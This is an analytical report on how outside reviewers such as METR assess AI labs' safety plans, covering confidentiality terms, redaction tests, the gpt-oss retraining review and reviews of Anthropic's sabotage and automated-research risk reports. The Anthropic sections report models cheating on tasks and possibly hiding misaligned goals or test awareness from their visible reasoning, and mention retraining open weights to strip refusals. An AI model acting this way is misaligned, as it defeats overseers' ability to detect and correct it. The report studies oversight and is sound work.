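An NDA without exceptions could prevent a reviewer who finds evidence of serious danger from telling anyone outside the lab. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing on the exceptions in advance. If a court or regulator demanded information, the reviewer would notify the lab if the law allowed and ask for anything sensitive to be kept confidential. The agreement would also preserve whistleblowing rights and include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against reviewers for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

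A lab that fears lawsuits may not want to share board minutes and incident reports with outsiders, because a court may then be able to obtain them more easily. But if the lab responds by demanding long notice periods before any disclosure, a warning could arrive too late. The paper acknowledges this tension but doesn't fully resolve it.

For dangers that don't involve a legal demand, Charnock and colleagues propose that reviewers go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. If a particularly serious problem remained unresolved, the reviewers could send a government body a largely unredacted report. METR's public account of its March 2026 tests of Anthropic's monitoring describes no formal procedure like this. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but it is unclear what METR could have done if the company had refused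 to act.

There appears to be no documentation of whether any current agreement allows a reviewer to warn a government of imminent danger without the lab's consent. A reviewer who signed an agreement without a clause permitting this would have to work out their legal position during the emergency.

### Four sets of terms compared

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compiled, partly from a survey, what eight AI companies had disclosed about their dealings with outside evaluators. Most of this concerned model testing rather than the review of safety plans, but it gives a baseline for METR's later agreements. OpenAI let evaluators who tested a released model on their own publish without approval, but those who tested a model before release were under an NDA and needed approval. OpenAI also had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new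 models. The institute found nothing on the subject from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

| Term | Company answers, November 2025 | METR's 2025 review for Anthropic | METR's February–March 2026 assessment | METR's 2026 Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | Anthropic and xAI: company review first. OpenAI: approval for work before release. Z.ai: no approval needed after release | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | No company approval; courtesy draft one week ahead | OpenAI gave feedback and METR made edits |
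| Redaction | Possible at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Informal understanding that review was only to prevent leaks | Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Openness about the arrangement | Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators | METR described the process but could not publish the checklist answers | METR described the terms and their weaknesses | OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe scope and terms |
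| Withdrawal | Not stated | Not stated | Silent exit until a company approved a disclosure | Not stated |
| Payment | Google DeepMind paid evaluators | None | None | None, but about $400,000 in free credits |
| Time | Longest access: 2–3 weeks at OpenAI, 3–5 at Google DeepMind, over 5 at xAI | About ten weeks from draft to publication | Four-week assessment window | Six days on site, after a plan for two |

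Some labs also described protections for evaluators. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai said they did not log or keep evaluators' inputs or the models' outputs. OpenAI offered the same on request, where technically feasible. This helps prevent the labs from obtaining test questions, although Google DeepMind added that evaluators share prompts and responses where both sides agree.

METR's terms improved in some respects and worsened in others from one engagement to the next. The terms of the early 2026 assessment removed company approval but introduced the silent exit. The Hugging Face agreement made it impossible to hide that an investigation had taken place, but it let OpenAI remove almost any fact from the report.

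### Redaction statements and four tests

METR's main answer to broad redaction rights is a redaction summary statement, a short notice at the top of a report about whether the cuts affect its conclusions. In the Hugging Face report, METR states that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI tried to agree on a description of each redaction, and those descriptions appear in the text. An unimportant cut could go unmentioned. METR would have to change the statement only if OpenAI had removed something important and the two could not agree on how to describe it.

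The *Frontier Risk Report* has a similar statement covering all four companies. METR cautioned that deciding what counted as important was subjective, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any mention in the report. Readers of such a statement therefore know that METR thinks its conclusions would stand without the missing material, but not how much is missing, and they might have weighed it differently.

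The November 2026 statement was qualified, meaning it came with a reservation, because Anthropic had redacted so much. METR added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Much of the missing evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. Readers lose more when this kind of evidence is redacted, because they can't try out a different interpretation.

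A reviewer can also judge the cuts a lab makes to its own report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR its sabotage report with and without the cuts and asked it to apply four tests.

The scope test covers what kind of material the lab removed, and how much. METR found that Anthropic's cuts were fairly small. They concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, which assured readers that there were no hidden gaps.

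For the justification test, METR considered whether it agreed with the lab's stated reasons for the redactions. Anthropic gave two, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that the redacted material fell into those categories. Commercially sensitive information can still be important to the public, so the balance test weighs the lab's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR judged that publishing each redacted item would have had marginal or negative value for transparency or safety.

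Under the materiality test, the reviewer checks whether any of the cuts bear on its disagreements with the report. METR interpreted this more broadly and also looked for cuts to material that supported its agreement. It found some in the information Anthropic had used to rule out dramatic differences in ability between certain models, including an estimate of the increase in "effective compute". Effective compute measures how much computation a model's performance would have taken with a fixed set of algorithms. METR recommended that the public version at least summarise what was missing, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. METR could not directly verify the estimates, so when it found a redaction reasonable, it was not confirming the redacted information.

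METR (2026) used the same four tests the following March on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. The tests compare the private text with the public one, so their main weakness is that they miss anything the lab left out of both. Reviewers can partly make up for this by asking questions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

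### One unwelcome finding under each agreement

Suppose a lab's public safety plan promises constant monitoring of its internal AI agents. A reviewer discovers that the monitoring was off for nine days in May and that nobody at the lab noticed. The monitoring is working again by the time of the review, so knowing about the lapse would be of little use to a criminal or a competitor, but the lapse is embarrassing and not public.

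Under the terms that companies reported in November 2025, an evaluator with access only to the model would probably never learn about the gap. If an employee mentioned it during testing before release, the evaluator could publish it only with approval at OpenAI, or after a review that could lead to redactions at Anthropic and xAI. The public might learn only that an outside group had tested the model, and in Google DeepMind's case might not learn which group.

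Under METR's 2025 terms, the finding would go into a review that Anthropic had to read before publication. If the company kept to the informal understanding, it might remove the dates but would leave METR's judgement that the monitoring claim was wrong. The public would then learn that the plan had a serious flaw, and perhaps what it was. If the company broke the understanding, METR would have to rely on the wording of an NDA that the public has not seen.

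Under the February to March 2026 terms, the lab could have let METR publish the finding or insisted on anonymity. With anonymity, readers might have learned that "one participant" had a nine-day gap, which would have cast some suspicion on the other three participants. The lab could also have had the finding redacted, and METR would have noted the redaction if it considered the gap highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. If the lab had not yet approved any disclosure, it could have left without the public knowing that it had taken part.

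Under the Hugging Face terms, the public would at least know that an investigation had happened and what it covered. OpenAI could still redact the nine days, though METR could signal that something important was missing. The scope would also matter. OpenAI had set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July 2026, and its planned fixes were out of scope. A gap in May would fall outside those dates, so the investigators might never have reason to look for it.

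The terms that Charnock and colleagues propose would most reliably get the finding to the public. The lab could remove technical details that exposed a continuing weakness, but it could not remove mention of the gap itself. It would also have to publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and how it planned to carry them out.

Publication can still discourage labs from agreeing to a review. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that outsiders could keep a review confidential where it might reveal poor internal processes, since companies would have less to fear and might be more open. In the invented case, confidentiality could get the monitoring fixed sooner. But everyone who had relied on the public promise would still believe it, and the lab would face no outside pressure if it left the monitoring as it was.

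Better clauses can't entirely remove the pressure on a reviewer who needs the lab to invite them back. METR faces this pressure even where its contract lets it speak. During the early 2026 assessment, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In the Hugging Face investigation, it was aware that a harsh report might deter labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR disclosed all this itself and stood by its conclusions.

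### How reviewers protect what they learn

Labs will grant generous terms only to reviewers who can keep secrets. METR has six confidentiality levels, ranging from public information to material that only a few of its own staff may see. They cover funding and policy work as well as models. METR says it puts the level at the start of document and messaging channel names so that staff don't have to remember it. Nobody can share a document outside the organisation without explicitly marking it for that purpose.

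METR gives unreleased models animal codenames, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and refer to its maker as the "playful-panda lab". For every evaluation, METR creates a secret copy of its software that only the people on that project can open. These silos limit the damage from a careless remark or a break-in, but fewer colleagues can check the work.

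New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one mock interviews. They learn, for example, not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since a few denials could reveal by elimination which one it can access. METR also warns them about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong in each.

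The rules also limit what staff can say in public debate. They can point out that a lab's safety framework lacks a recommended component, because anyone can check that. But they should avoid saying that no lab has a model close to doing some task, presumably because listeners would take it as a hint about unreleased models. Some of the people who know most about unreleased AI can therefore use only public documents when they argue about it.

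The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August 2026 show where such precautions can fail. The theft of an access key in March, mentioned earlier, began with a personal cloud server where a researcher was running AI agents. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, but the server held a METR key for public models. A flaw in an app the researcher had built with AI left the server open to the internet for several days. METR did not notice how many credits the thief was using, because its own evaluations use many credits and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have revealed the theft.

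The May incident came closer to exposing the labs' secrets. While attackers were searching METR's public systems for weaknesses, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid them a reward. The attackers had probed the same place in passing, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or reached any private data. The incident shows that METR's barriers depend on people filing information at the right level.

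METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated the attacks. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems and hired a head of security. After the March theft, it alerted the AI company whose credits the thief had used. NDAs probably require such a warning, but outsiders have to infer this clause too. Before publishing its account of both incidents, METR showed it to several of the companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response to their feedback.

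## Outside advice before a plan or test method is final

Outsiders can also read a safety plan or test method while it is still a draft and suggest improvements. The same organisation may advise on drafts and assess finished work. In October 2025, METR published an account of its advice to OpenAI on a test method and, five days later, its verdict on Anthropic's completed sabotage report.

Advice is easier to act on before a test is run. If an outsider points out then that the test is too easy, the lab can write harder questions. If a reviewer makes the same point after the results are published, the lab has to repeat the test, perhaps after releasing the model, and it has a reason to defend the original.

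The drawback is that readers see only the final text. They can't tell whether the adviser found no faults, found faults that the lab fixed, or found faults that it ignored, so a lab that thanks its outside experts gets some credit in all three cases.

Giving advice can also compromise a later assessment. People who helped design a method may be slow to see its faults, and the lab can answer their criticism by saying that they saw the draft. METR's informal comments on early drafts of Anthropic's risk reports raise this problem because METR later reviewed the finished versions.

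### The question behind the gpt-oss review

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. Once someone has a copy of the weights, OpenAI cannot add safeguards to it or cut off that person's access, as it could with a model on its own servers. That person can also retrain the copy to stop refusing harmful requests. Testing the models as released would therefore not show how dangerous they could become.

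OpenAI needed to know whether a malicious actor could train the larger model to the "High" threshold of its Preparedness Framework, either in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether the release would add much to the dangerous biological abilities of existing open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this by retraining the model itself. The researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker who had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

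OpenAI asked three outside parties to review this method: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. It did not ask them to repeat the retraining. OpenAI later explained that few organisations outside the major labs have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That seems a good reason, because an outsider with weaker tools would probably have produced a less capable model and a falsely reassuring result.

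But outsiders don't need those tools to test a model that the lab has already retrained. SecureBio, which was also an adviser on the release, tested the retrained gpt-oss on biology. It found the model generally stronger than DeepSeek's open model R1 but less reliable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High.

### What the reviewers saw and recommended

The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI received the reviewers' recommendations before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, so it could still change the method without discarding its main results.

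Recommendations had to concern additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. An adviser therefore could not recommend another three months of work. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights (METR, 2025). OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

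METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% on OpenAI's version. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so it seemed especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High.

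METR asked OpenAI to check that ProtocolQA gave reliable scores and to include more similar material in the retraining, so that a low score would not just reflect a lack of practice. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated the scores on an earlier version and retested all the models. It also added related training data and a new test based on 52 laboratory protocols not available online.

Three more urgent recommendations were to show how results changed with more computing power at test time, to specify what resources a less well-equipped attacker would have, and to separate refusals from genuine failures. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

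METR's last urgent request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decided through a "holistic process" that weighed test results along with other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the paper, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had set them.

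Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell what result would have counted as High. The choice of human baseline alone can make a large difference. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI accepted much of METR's advice on how to test the model, but remained free to decide what the results meant.

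The retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, and the company released the weights.

### Two accounts of the same advice

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records 22 recommendations from the three reviewers. OpenAI said it had acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency.

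According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from the request for criteria, which OpenAI listed as implemented and METR considered only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on additional tests and one of three requests for information. It did not adopt METR's single suggestion about safeguards.

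The totals don't quite add up. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five. METR marked six as urgent, so at most 11 could have been urgent, not the 12 reported. OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions or classified some differently, but readers can't check this without a list of who recommended what.

OpenAI later said it had given its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt. The model card explains only the three urgent ones, so the other eight have no public explanation. One of the three was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal that no other test did. Another was to give the model several attempts in every test and use the best one, which OpenAI expected to add little. The third was to compare refusals by open and closed models,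 which OpenAI thought would not be very informative.

In the model card, OpenAI also said it had engaged the experts to "independently review and validate" its method. METR published its own account 11 weeks after the release and described a narrower job, which did not include an overall assessment of the model. Until then, someone who read only the model card could easily have thought that METR endorsed the release.

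METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR said its conclusions did not change, but readers had less evidence of what the advice had achieved.

Sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 suggest why outside advice often stays hidden. They treat the outsider's work for OpenAI and the agreement's terms as confidential. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. Unless an exception applied, advisers bound by such terms would need OpenAI's permission to publish even a list of their recommendations.

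### What current frameworks promise

All twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 included some form of accountability, but that can mean internal oversight or outside advice. The commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave most decisions about advice on drafts to each company.

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current on 2 December 2026. Under that version, the company will "usually" seek feedback on a draft risk report from trusted outsiders with relevant expertise. Any feedback they give goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before those two approve the report. The policy does not require the two executives to answer or publish it. They must then share feedback from inside the company with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy does not mention sharing the outsiders'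 feedback.

Outsiders have a stronger position in Anthropic's formal external reviews. The company chooses the reviewers in consultation with its board, and since April 2026 it has also needed the Trust's approval. It asks them for a public report within 30 days, including recommendations for reducing risk. But the reviewers normally receive the risk report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so they assess a finished text. Their recommendations could still improve the next one. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering the reviewers' questions but has not committed to responding to their recommendations.

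The policy has no equivalent outside step for changes to the policy itself, but readers have still influenced it. After version 3.0 came out in February 2026, they noted that its language about doubling AI progress could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified the wording five weeks later and recorded why, though it did not name the readers. If it had published a draft for comment, it might have fixed the ambiguity before the policy took effect, without needing any confidentiality agreements.

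Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach and published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The newer document has a section on input from external experts. Under the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of threats that OpenAI tests for. OpenAI makes threshold decisions holistically, as it did for gpt-oss, so it is hard to tell how much any one piece of outside advice counted.

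In its November 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI said it hoped to use method reviews in other cases where outsiders could not practically run the tests. OpenAI itself invites the experts. Its published answers to the gpt-oss reviewers set a useful precedent, but they do not commit it to answering every adviser.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. On its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so it can decide whether to seek outside input unless a law or another rule requires it. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the new version an improvement overall, but found its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

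### A public log of advice and answers

A lab could make outside advice much easier to check by publishing a numbered log. For each recommendation, the log would state who made it, how urgent they thought it was, what the lab did and why, and where the change appears in the final text. The adviser would then add their own judgement of the response. The published accounts of the gpt-oss review contain enough material to reconstruct a few entries:

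| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's account | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA is reliable | Added training data and a similar new test | Implemented |
| Show the effect of more computing power at test time | Added plots for biology and cybersecurity | Implemented, with plots for one test |
| Specify a low-resource attacker's means | Stated assumptions, with cost estimates to follow | Implemented |
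| Give clear criteria for High | Clarified the criteria and kept ProtocolQA | Partly addressed; criteria not published |

The last column matters because "adopted" can mean anything from a full change to a single graph. For the same reason, the share of recommendations a lab adopts is a poor measure of how well it listens. A lab could adopt nine minor suggestions and decline the one that would have delayed a release.

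The log would also need a fixed record of the draft. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions of its policy, but these don't show what an adviser changed before publication. If a draft is too sensitive to publish, the lab could deposit a dated copy with a third party and let the adviser describe the main differences between the draft and the published version.

METR would ideally have labs publish their criteria for decisions about thresholds and not revise them for each new model. New tests can make that difficult, so METR suggests that labs instead share regular updates to their criteria with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them. Reviewers could then see whether the lab had moved a threshold after learning the result.

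Some recommendations in a public log would reveal weaknesses that the lab hasn't fixed, and a lab that expects criticism for every refusal may ask for less advice. The lab could withhold sensitive details but still include those recommendations in the log's total, and publish the log with the final plan rather than during drafting. Before starting, advisers could also insist on the right to approve any description of their role and to publish their own account on the day of the release. If they later assess the same plan, they should disclose which parts they advised on, and preferably let someone else assess those parts.

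## Reviewing a finished risk report: Anthropic and METR, 2025 to 2026

Once a lab has written out its whole argument, an outsider can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026. In all five, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but criticised how Anthropic had argued for that conclusion.

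### The pilot, August to October 2025

Anthropic's staff wrote the first report as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own, against its makers' intentions, in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible.

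They examined nine routes to such a catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, poisoned training data for later models and interference with decisions in a major government. Three general claims counted against all nine. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

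METR began its official review on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small team a draft that showed the planned redactions and the replacement text. The team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic wanted public comments on the argument and the redactions.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team had drafted an internal review of the report, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. Anthropic also shared sample data from its earlier alignment tests, which look for signs of unintended goals, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold in its safety framework.

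METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, and followed up on five subjects that came up in the answers and the unredacted text:

- **Monitoring.** METR wanted evidence that the company's monitors were accurate, and Anthropic supplied some.
- **A "deceptive AI" persona.** Early snapshots of the model had sometimes shown one. Anthropic shared evidence about it and about the measures taken against it.
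- **Growth in effective compute.** Anthropic at first gave a little information about how it had estimated the increase between models, and later gave more.
- **Training pressure on the chain of thought.** METR asked how much there had been.
- **Whistleblowing.** Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of staff breaking its policy in ways related to sabotage.

METR had few ways to check these answers independently. It had held only one staff interview by the time it published, and it noticed no substantial inconsistency between that interview and the checklist.

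Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR based its final assessment on a draft it received on 26 October, and Anthropic published the report two days later with the internal and external reviews. METR was therefore assessing a text it had helped to improve, and the public could not see how strong Anthropic's case had been before METR commented.

### What the pilot found

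The question about training pressure led to the most useful discovery. Anthropic had first told METR that it had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can make written reasoning misleading, and much of Anthropic's case depended on trusting what Opus 4 wrote. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of the report. It later described publicly, in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, how it had dealt with such pressure in three of its models.

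METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic. An outsider with only the public report could not have found it, and testing the model might not have revealed it either. But Anthropic had given the wrong answer in good faith, and it would probably have gone uncorrected if METR had not pressed the point. METR did not examine all of Anthropic's other answers as closely.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. It found no critical issues, which it defined as those likely to affect that conclusion. The fall from 23 issues to 12 is only a rough measure of the review's effect, because some of the 12 were new and Anthropic had settled other points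 in conversation or in writing.

Two of the remaining significant issues concerned what a model might leave out of its visible reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned not to mention misaligned goals, particularly if training had discouraged it from mentioning them. It also thought the model might recognise a test without visibly reasoning about it, and that Anthropic had been too confident in ruling this out. If a model has learned to leave such things out, their absence from its chain of thought during a test does not show that its goals are harmless or that it took the test for real work.

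The other significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, mainly spoiling safety research and poisoning training data. That difficulty depends heavily on a lab's precautions, and METR noted that current systems could conceivably carry out such sabotage at a lab that took none.

Several minor issues concerned evidence that sounded stronger than it was. Anthropic cited trials in which auditors had found a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR was not surprised, because the flaw was broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought the trials gave little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle. Anthropic had also cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its training) as a sign of limited ability, but METR considered the two largely unrelated.

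METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, and mostly agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It based this judgement partly on experience with earlier models and partly on Opus 4's limited abilities. The second reason gets weaker as models become more capable. METR told Anthropic that it would eventually need ways to show the limits of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

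### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, took a month. Anthropic shared a draft of the report on 11 February 2026, METR returned a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 12 March, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

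This time METR published its reviews of both drafts, so readers could see what the exchange had changed. METR recommended the review of the February draft because that review assessed the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues, which left six significant and nine minor ones.

In its review of the February draft, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic did not clearly say what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, and wanted claims that a test could prove wrong. It also questioned Anthropic's focus on reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main source of dangerous goals, since other stages of training might produce them too. METR repeated neither objection in its review of the March draft.

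The main disagreement was still over Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain", partly because it knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR counted 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated while METR was measuring its time horizon, compared with five for Opus 4.5. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts. METR warned that its comparisons between the models were not rigorous, because it had used different software and different methods of detecting cheating. None of the behaviour was severe, but if the assessment had missed it, the assessment might also have missed something worse.

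METR also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, five of the 16 had initially answered differently. Three had said it was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that following up with people who had given the worrying answer could have pressured them to withdraw it.

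Private correspondence resolved some issues and raised doubts about others. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that staff had done a basic check and found nothing to suggest that those tasks were worse than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

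In another message, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of private information in the report.

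Having reviewed the pilot helped METR assess the new report. In 2025, Anthropic's conclusion had depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since a rival with weaker safeguards might give the model more opportunities for sabotage. METR noticed that the new report left out this condition and rated the omission a significant issue.

Among other things, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, up from 10%.

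### The automated research section, May 2026

METR gave its most critical verdict on 8 May, about the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that dealt with AI automating research. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

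The staff survey was again a large part of the problem. METR criticised its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The miscounted answer mentioned earlier further weakened the survey.

METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had mostly considered whether AI could fully automate research, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. If the pace of progress doubled while humans still did part of the work, safety researchers and governments would have half as long to prepare for each new level of ability. A survey about replacing an entry-level researcher would not measure that speedup.

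METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The test results seem to be better evidence than the absence of reports, because a lab that had automated part of its research might have good commercial reasons not to announce it.

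METR again published two versions of its review. The later one, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, accounted for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public text, but its main criticism was still that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

By its next report, Anthropic was judging its models by an updated threshold that covers acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic lists this update among the changes to its policy since February. The change can't be credited to METR, because Anthropic had clarified the threshold before the May review came out. But it shifted the argument from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was already speeding them up.

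### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR reviewed two of its sections, with very different levels of access.

In the section on misalignment, Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review, published on 20 October, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for six METR employees, so they did not benefit from that access. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

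In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

The reviewers had only the text, so they could check the logic of Anthropic's eight linked claims but not whether the monitors performed as well as the company reported.

By then, the report included some of METR's earlier concerns. Anthropic listed as limitations that its models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. It also included a section on evaluations of its automated monitoring, which METR had recommended in 2025. Anthropic may have made these additions for its own reasons, but they show that it no longer argued as if those questions were settled.

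METR had far more information for its review of the section on automated research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers between 12 August and 29 October. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

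Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but expressed less certainty in the private version of its report. Brinsa recounts that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

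The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. METR's companion assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. After October 2025, the company's scores rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic could reasonably say that its best estimate was just under 2, but not that the true figure was safely below the threshold.

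According to Brinsa, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate does not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold, because the pace could have changed between July and October.

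Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly be a substantial part of the explanation for the increase. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate and other factors 0.2 times. METR was quite unsure of this split and thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

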